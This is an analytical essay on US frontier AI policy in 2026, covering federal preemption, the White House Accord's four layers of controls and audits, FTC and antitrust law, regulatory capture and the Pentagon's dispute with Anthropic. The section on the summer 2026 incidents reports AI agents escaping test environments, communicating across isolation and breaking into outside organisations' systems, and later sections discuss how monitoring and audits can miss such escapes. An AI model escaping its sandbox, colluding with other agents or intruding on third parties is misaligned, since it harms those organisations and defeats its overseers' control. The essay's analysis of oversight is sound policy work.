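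A national law could protect companies from future state laws as well as existing ones. A developer might accept a stricter federal rule now in return for an assurance that no state will later adopt something like SB 1047. That assurance depends on whether the federal rule is a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which states may build on. Companies that want uniformity need a ceiling, while most defenders of state law would accept only a floor.

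Companies now offer more in return for relief from state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI mainly asked for that relief. In September 2026 it asked for compulsory monitoring, incident reports and tests that a model would have to pass before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These duties would be heavier than any in SB 53.

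### What the 2026 midterm elections change

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice.

Trahan has since changed her terms. Her outline of 19 November would make the FRONTIER Act's protections a minimum instead of a maximum, so a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the new version, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

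The Democrats' new majorities are large enough to block a federal ceiling they dislike, but not to enact a federal floor by themselves. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than Democrats have. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that none of the three speakers at a debate on 1 December was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

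States are likely to regulate frontier AI before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require published safety plans and incident reports, and is considering mandatory audits. If these states write different rules, companies' costs will rise, and Democrats in Congress can ask for more in exchange for a national standard.

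Two days after the election, Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that had opposed SB 1047, SB 53 and the early versions of SB 813, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

Even a federal floor could lead to disputes, because somebody has to decide which of two laws protects people better. Suppose a federal law requires companies to report ten kinds of incident within 15 days, and a state requires reports of only five kinds but within 72 hours. Unless Congress writes a test for such cases, companies and states will have to go to court, and companies won't know which deadline applies until a judge rules.

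## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of promises about AI safety. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Each company promised to monitor its models, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the monitoring worked. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but no law requires the companies to keep them.

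### The incidents of summer 2026

AI companies measure how well a model can hack by giving it targets inside a closed test environment. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of these environments and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

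Other companies then disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment. PYMNTS reports that some of the targeted organisations never noticed. Avoiding the companies' products would not have protected them, because the models had escaped from the companies' own tests.

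On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI announced it was cancelling the release of its newest model. Internal tests had shown that the model didn't meet safety standards, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026).

### What the companies and their employees wanted

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and later counts passed 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

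The developers wanted governments to be able to arrange a pause later, but they didn't ask for one now, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. One useful tool would be a way to verify that a rival had stopped a training run.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published his plan for a standards body two weeks earlier. AI companies would fund it, independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, and start-ups would be exempt. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considered a similar regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration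 Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had made no further progress.

Some influential people opposed the idea. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a federal AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China imposed no such delay (Fortune, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the standards body in a phone call that summer (Scripps News, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

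On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. He also proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. An embedded evaluator could ask about a test while it was running, whereas a visiting auditor mostly sees records afterwards. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

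Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the warnings about AI "irresponsible", and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX".

### How Zuckerberg's draft became the Accord

The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had said in September that there was "no consensus" among the companies about safety standards and that they should meet to work some out. Later that month he sat next to Zuckerberg at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea for the Accord to their conversation.

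Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped win support among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’*).

| Proposal | Main supporters | Result in the Accord |
|---|---|---|
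| International tools for slowing AI development | Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" | Left out |
| Mandatory tests, and an agency that can block a model | Amodei | Left out, though the text allows that laws may make sense "over time" |
| A standards body that tests models before release | Hassabis, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Replaced by regular meetings between the companies |
| Outside evaluators embedded in companies | Amodei, with Altman | Reduced to an "external auditor or evaluator" |
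| No new regulator | Sacks, and reportedly Zuckerberg | Adopted |

Zuckerberg and Huang reportedly resisted the more ambitious ideas during drafting, which helps explain these results. Amodei had asked for much more, but he also signed. He may have judged that a weak agreement that included Meta was better than a strong proposal that nobody enacted.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. The Accord has no penalty for staying out. Nadella had praised Hassabis's more demanding plan in July, so the fact that Microsoft didn't sign doesn't show that he thought the Accord was too strict.

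### How the four layers work

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also "ensure" that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
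2. An internal team: employees check that the controls work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator: an independent outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. A board committee: independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company deals with what they found.

The phrase "operating as intended" limits what an audit can reveal. If a company scans its logs every Sunday for agents that have contacted outside computers, an auditor can confirm that the scan runs and that alerts reach the right people. But an agent that escapes on a Monday has six days before the next scan, and the auditor's task doesn't clearly include judging whether weekly scans are enough. The promise to "ensure" that models don't hack is stronger, because an auditor could treat any escape as proof that a control had failed.

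Several layers are better than one only if they can fail separately. The chance that an escape goes unnoticed is

$$P = m_1 \times m_2 \times m_3$$

where $m_1$ is the chance that the controls miss it, $m_2$ the chance that the internal team then misses it too, and $m_3$ the chance that the auditor misses what the team missed. If the controls miss 20% of escapes and the team and the auditor each miss half of what reaches them, 5% go unnoticed. If the auditor sees only the records that the team provides, $m_3$ is close to 1 and the figure rises to about 10%. Inspectors at the Davis-Besse reactor had this problem, because the NRC and INPO both relied on the operator's account. The board committee doesn't appear in the formula because it reads what the others report.

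### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord sets no common standard for the controls. It also has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard notes. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but until those standards exist, each company decides what "robust" controls are.

Companies don't have to publish what the auditors find, so a customer can't compare Google's audit with Meta's. The auditor also can't stop a release. It reports to the board committee, which could ask for a delay, but the Accord doesn't require the company to fix a problem before the release.

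The accord sets no penalty for a breach and doesn't define "independent". Each company is to "partner with" its auditor, which in practice leaves the company to choose and pay the auditor. Musk told reporters that the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework", but the text contains no such arrangement. Rivals would probably be stricter auditors than a firm that hoped to be hired again, but few companies would let a competitor see their models.

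### The deadlines set on 3 December

The September text had no dates. Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December to set some, and CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement on the result. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the passage on the roadmap.

| Step | Date | The White House's wording |
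|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Have the board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

Under this wording, a company that agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December has broken its word if it has none on 1 January, while a company whose board committee hasn't met by the end of January has only missed a target and can say that it tried. The White House therefore used its weakest wording for the board committee, which would have to act on a bad audit.

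The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work with little to measure the companies against. The statement sets no date for completing the audits or for the technical controls, although the companies must announce a timeline for the controls by the end of December. It is also unclear whether all six companies will have the same "minimum internal standards" or each will write its own.

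The administration will report on AI at about the same time. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. They have 120 days to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and write a report on AI's risks and opportunities.

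If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, a day after the Accord's last deadlines. The report's stated subject doesn't include whether the companies met those deadlines, though it could easily cover that too.

### When a broken promise is deception

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if it misleads customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

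The companies have made the second part easier to argue by writing in the Accord that the four layers would give customers confidence in the technology, a point Zuckerberg repeated to reporters. A bank choosing between two AI agents might well prefer one whose developer had promised an outside audit.

Whether the FTC could show that a company misled people depends on what the company promised. The word "robust" is so vague that almost any company can claim to have robust controls. A company that claims to have an independent auditor when it has none has clearly deceived its customers. The case would be harder if the company had honestly meant to hire an auditor and then publicly changed its mind. A case based on the December dates would be harder still, because they come from a White House statement, though the FTC would have a stronger case if the companies had repeated the dates to their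 customers.

Even a successful case might not cost the company much at first. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can order the company to stop and impose duties that often last 20 years. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way of getting customers' money back. Penalties of more than $50,000 per violation apply when a company breaks an existing order.

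Meta has been through both stages. The FTC's 2012 order against the company, then called Facebook, carried no fine. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The settlement also required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee on its board and hire an outside assessor whom the FTC can approve or remove. Meta has therefore had to operate a binding version of the Accord's third and fourth layers, for privacy instead of AI safety.

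The FTC may not want to bring such a case, since its chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force for the president who signed the Accord. State attorneys general can use their states' consumer laws, and Crowell & Moring notes that they are investigating AI companies more aggressively. Unfortunately, deception law exposes a company that makes a precise promise to more risk than one that makes a vague promise, and it doesn't apply to a company that signs nothing.

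### Whether rivals may coordinate on safety or pace

Amodei saw an antitrust problem with his proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that he asked the government in his September essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work.

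Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint, not to a company slowing down by itself.

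The plaintiffs first have to show that an agreement existed. The companies' leaders publicly praised Amodei's essay on the same day, but praising an essay isn't promising to delay a product. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement and not just similar behaviour. The plaintiffs also cite "Pacing the Frontier", which is weak evidence because antitrust law generally protects people who jointly ask the government for a policy, even one that would reduce competition.

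If the companies had agreed to slow down, safety might be a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society argued before the Supreme Court that its rule against engineers competing on price prevented low bids that would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that the society couldn't defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous, because that was a matter for Congress. AI companies that agreed to stop racing because racing is dangerous would make a very similar argument. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

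Companies have more freedom to agree on safety standards than on when to release models. Competitors often write technical standards together, and courts usually weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. If the six signatories agree on a test of whether an agent can escape from a test environment, each company can still develop and release models as fast as it likes, provided the models pass. If they instead agree that nobody will release a stronger model before June, they have restricted what customers can buy.

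A standard can also restrict competition if small rivals can't afford to meet it. The regular meetings the Accord calls for may raise antitrust concerns too, according to Crowell & Moring, which points to the lawsuits over the companies' alleged coordination on pace.

Altman and Amodei may therefore both be right. Companies can probably do much of the work on common tests without an exemption, but an agreement on pace would be risky without one. Trump's signature doesn't protect the companies, because government approval of a private agreement doesn't by itself prevent customers from suing.

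A waiver from the Justice Department would have the same weakness, so the companies would need a law. Congress could write a new one, or the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence when they take part in certain voluntary agreements the government sponsors for national defence. In either case, officials could attend the discussions and make sure the companies were talking about safety.

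### A fast first step, or a substitute for law

Zuckerberg's idea became a signed document in about a week, while Congress had not passed a frontier AI law after years of debate. The Accord includes companies that had stayed out of other arrangements. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code and wasn't among the five companies with American testing agreements. TechCentral described xAI as the only major frontier laboratory outside the Frontier Model Forum. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", and the text leaves room for Congress to turn the four layers into law.

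A signed promise could make such a law easier to pass. The FRONTIER Act in the House contains many of the same ideas, including outside evaluation and stronger corporate governance. A company that has publicly called audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" will find it harder to tell Congress that audits are unworkable. The board committees may help too, since a director who has received a written warning can't easily claim later that the board wasn't told.

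Critics want legal duties now and worry that voluntary commitments will make legislation less likely. Their worry fits Fleckinger and Glachant's model, in which visible voluntary effort gives a government less reason to legislate. Two weeks before the signing, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Trump, who had already rejected calls to slow down, presented the Accord as proof that the companies were "going to police themselves".

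There is little sign so far that the Accord has stopped a law. The administration's plan for a self-regulatory body had stalled before Zuckerberg wrote his draft. In Congress, Lori Trahan published tougher terms for the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the signing, and the Democrats' victory in November gave her party more influence over the text.

The greater danger is that the Accord becomes the model for a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. A main objection to earlier attempts at preemption was that they put nothing in place of the state laws, and the Accord gives supporters of preemption a replacement to offer. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* describes the administration's aim in 2025 as a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would supersede conflicting state laws. A statute that copied the Accord's four layers word for word would fit that description,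 but it would be a poor replacement for Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois law lets the attorney general read the auditor's whole report, while the Accord doesn't require a company to show it to anyone outside.

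## How regulators are captured and what protects them

Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House Accord, which is meant to make Meta and its rivals safer. AI companies also supply much of the information, staff and money that governments use to oversee them. This influence becomes regulatory capture only when the companies use it to steer policy consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards their own.

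According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI fits this description closely.

### What AI policy experts said in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews about the channels AI companies were using to influence American policy. The interviews were held in January and February 2024, mostly with academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups.

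| Channel | Interviews that called it important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Officials' deference to companies' status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

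The counts don't measure how well each channel works. Wei and colleagues found their interviewees through searches, expert lists and referrals instead of at random, and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which ones mattered. The interviews took place before California's fight over SB 1047 and before the industry's large political committees existed.

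Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

### Dependence on company information

A regulator that can't examine a product independently has to trust the maker's account, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. The maker can mislead without lying by leaving out unwelcome details or choosing flattering examples. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they know them better than anyone else.

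Outside testers often depend on the company too. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that they tend to get less access to a model than the company's own staff, and proposes adjusting the hours they spend on testing to reflect this:

$$T = \sum_i h_i \times \iota_i \times \alpha_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the number of hours that evaluator $i$ spends, $\iota_i$ is the evaluator's independence on a scale up to 1, and $\alpha_i$ is the level of access. Mehta suggests an access value of 1 for testers who have the model's weights and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions, though these numbers are placeholders. A fully independent team that spends 1,000 hours sending questions would get credit for 200 hours, while one that spends 400 hours with the weights would get credit for all 400.

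Public consultations seem to give companies less of an advantage. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, which suggests that they weren't swamping officials with technical material. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources.

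This is evidence against capture through public comments alone, but it has little bearing on what companies tell officials in private. Because the study counted references to sources, it could also have missed a company's description of its own unpublished tests.

### Movement of staff between government and industry

An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to offend it. A former official who joins one brings useful contacts and knowledge of how the agency makes decisions. One interviewee expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Another recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had moved to Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. But Microsoft was already one of the most important AI companies, so it might have had two representatives anyway.

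People who led or set up the American and British governments' AI testing programmes have taken jobs in the industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. That October Rishi Sunak, who had founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither appointment shows that an official did a company a favour.

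Studies of other agencies have found mixed effects when officials move to industry jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had generally been tougher enforcers. One explanation is that a patent applicant benefits from a lenient examiner, while a law firm wants to hire a lawyer who wins. AI companies may want both friendly officials and capable ones, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

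### Agenda-setting and shared outlook

A company can influence a rule before anyone drafts it by showing officials what a reasonable rule might look like. Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments as examples of this agenda-setting. California's SB 53 later made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that agenda-setting isn't always harmful, and officials may copy a company's practice because it is a good one.

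In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 examples of 27 patterns they associate with capture. The most common were claims such as "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or contentious interpretations of existing laws. These counts are better evidence of attempts at influence than of success. Companies can also argue honestly, and sometimes correctly, that a rule will slow innovation.

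Officials may come to share the industry's outlook even if nobody lobbies them. Some defer to the people who build the technology. One interviewee said others like to be close to a "cool tech CEO". None of the interviewees thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry the way some American financial regulators had with banks. Many doubted that any targeted reform could prevent officials from coming to share the industry's outlook.

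### Company money for research and evaluation

Few universities can afford the computing power needed to study large models, so many researchers depend on AI companies for it. Interviewees said this could steer research towards questions useful to the companies. A company can also fund academics who already agree with it, so it doesn't need to change anyone's mind.

AI companies also pay for some evaluations of AI. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models, and had access to most of the problems. In January 2025 Epoch AI, the research group that built it, admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role. There is no evidence that this funding, or the computing credits that OpenAI gave METR, distorted the results, but it gives outsiders a reason to doubt them.

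### Drug review: fees, deadlines and safety

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on fees from drug companies to help fund its reviews. Under the Act, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) explains that a 1997 revision shortened the deadline for standard reviews to 10 months and kept it at six months for priority drugs.

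The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Faster reviews benefited companies and gave patients useful drugs sooner. Critics of the fees feared that the FDA would become too dependent on the companies it regulated.

A company owes the FDA's review fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, so the agency doesn't earn more by approving it. But the fee programme expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates new performance goals with the industry before Congress renews it. The industry therefore has more opportunity to influence how the FDA reviews drugs in general than to buy a particular approval.

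Daniel Carpenter, one of the two editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, studied the deadlines with Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker. In March 2008 they reported that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were later more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, but withdrawals are rare, so the 95% confidence interval was very wide, from 1.3 to 27.8.

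The FDA pointed out errors in the study's data. Carpenter accepted some of these corrections that July but said the agency's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. He stood by the conclusion. In the revised figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems. That is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

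Reviewers may be more likely to take until the deadline on drugs that are difficult to assess, which could explain the pattern without any rushing. If so, drugs that took even longer should have had at least as many problems, but the original study found that they had fewer.

Even if Carpenter is right, the study shows harm from time pressure rather than from capture. Congress accepted the deadlines, and patients had also campaigned for faster approvals. In the Harvard Gazette (2008), Carpenter suggested that more flexible reviews and steady growth in the FDA's resources might make drugs safer. AI testers face similar time pressure under the 30-day limit in the June 2026 order.

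### How to test an accusation of capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) warns that a plausible story of capture is often accepted as proof. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' new federal regulator. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view. His letter shows only what he expected, though scholars have often cited it as evidence that the railroads captured the commission.

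Carpenter and Moss's test requires anyone who alleges capture to provide:

1. a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that others can challenge with evidence or argument;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift.

Cédric O, a former senior French official, helped found the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company from some requirements. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned him.

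Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers can look for the public interest in the laws Congress has passed. That works when an agency is applying a law, but O was trying to influence the law itself. Someone alleging capture could instead look for the public interest in the European Parliament's position of June 2023, which also placed duties on developers of open models. Mistral's defenders could object that open models help researchers and small businesses.

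Policy did shift in Mistral's direction. The final EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Cédric O's lobbying meets the requirement that capture involve deliberate action.

Nobody has proved that his lobbying caused the change. France wanted a successful AI company of its own, so it might have opposed strict rules anyway. Germany and Italy opposed them too. Evidence that French officials changed their position after hearing from Mistral, or copied its wording into their proposals, would make the accusation much stronger.

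### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Regulators can most directly reduce their dependence on company information by employing their own experts, as the FAA's gaps in expertise on the 737 MAX suggest. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government. But many people with this expertise work for AI companies, so hiring them can bring the industry's outlook into the agency.

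Waiting periods, which stop officials from taking industry jobs for a time after they leave government, could help prevent capture. A long ban would remove a reason to be lenient if future AI testers behave like the patent examiners, but it would remove a reason to be tough if they behave like the SEC lawyers. It would also discourage engineers from joining the government, because their knowledge of AI would be out of date by the time they could return to industry. A ban on lobbying their former agency would restrict their careers less and still limit the use of their contacts.

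Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that rules requiring publication would do enough to curb industry influence. One thought making officials disclose meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. Publishing an agency's decisions and their results may help more. Carpenter could test the effect of deadlines because outsiders can learn when the FDA approves a drug and whether it later has problems. The FDA could also check his data. Nobody can study the American AI testing centre this way now that it has stopped publishing its findings.

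The FDA also shows that an agency can take industry money and still answer to the public. Rost rates the agency's accountability for AI medical devices as strong because it publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of harmful events and can recall products. But Rost warns that disclosure is less useful when overseers can't properly evaluate the system.

There is better evidence for using auditors whom the company doesn't choose. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people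 repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment doesn't show how much random assignment alone would have achieved, because the researchers changed several things at once. An audit of a chimney is also easier to repeat than an audit of a company's security practices. Still, the result is a good reason to question the Accord and Illinois's SB 315, which both let the company choose its auditor. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) acknowledges that even licensed private regulators may help their clients cheat, but argues that governments could watch five or ten of these regulators more easily than 1,000 companies.

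In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups a formal role in regulation. A group would see the information the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies and have the same right to take a company to court. The regulator would find it harder to be lenient with a company if someone else could see the deal and act on it. The groups might have their own agendas, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

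The case for including campaigners in rule-making rests mostly on theory. Campaigners complained that developers had separate workshops during the drafting of the EU's AI code of practice, which suggests that participation gives them less influence if the important conversations happen elsewhere.

### When the government puts pressure on the company

Governments can also use contracts and threats to make a company do what they want. In 2026, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, got into such a dispute with Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

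On 27 February, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, although the Department of War could have bought a different model instead. The department declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. It ordered Anthropic's products removed from its own systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) recounts.

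Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who can create a supply chain risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
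| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation overturned | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's supply chain designation of Anthropic "illegal and baseless". She cited an internal memo in which the department raised its assessment of the risk because Anthropic was talking to the press, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

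The appeals court focused on how Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority held that this was "manipulating" the product under the second law, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". This concern is serious because a military has to know whether its systems will work.

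Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

Anthropic's victory in California didn't remove the designation under the second law. The company was considering its options after the appeals ruling, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

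The department had good reason to reject a product that might refuse an order. Barring contractors from using it in their work for the department put more pressure on Anthropic. The majority's reasoning could also apply to other restrictions that a developer trains into a model, so companies that want defence work now have a reason to add fewer of them. The courts at least made the department defend its decision in public. Anthropic never got a ruling on the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline that June.

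### Whether a strict licence is easier to capture

Some opponents of AI licensing argue that it would give companies more reason to capture the regulator. A licence can keep rivals out of the market, which is one of the benefits Stigler thought industries most wanted from the state. If excluding one competitor would earn an established company an extra $200 million a year, the company could profitably spend almost that much each year influencing who gets a licence. It would have much less reason to spend money influencing a voluntary pledge, because the competitor could refuse to sign and keep selling its model.

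*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other industries, such as law, media and healthcare, might ask the regulator to restrict AI systems that threatened their business. A licensing agency would give an administration another way to punish a company it disliked, as the dispute with the Department of War suggests.

These are good reasons to be careful with licensing, but they don't make voluntary schemes safer. Companies have less need to capture a voluntary scheme if they can already write its terms, choose their own auditors and leave when they like. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules than about rules that kept competitors out.

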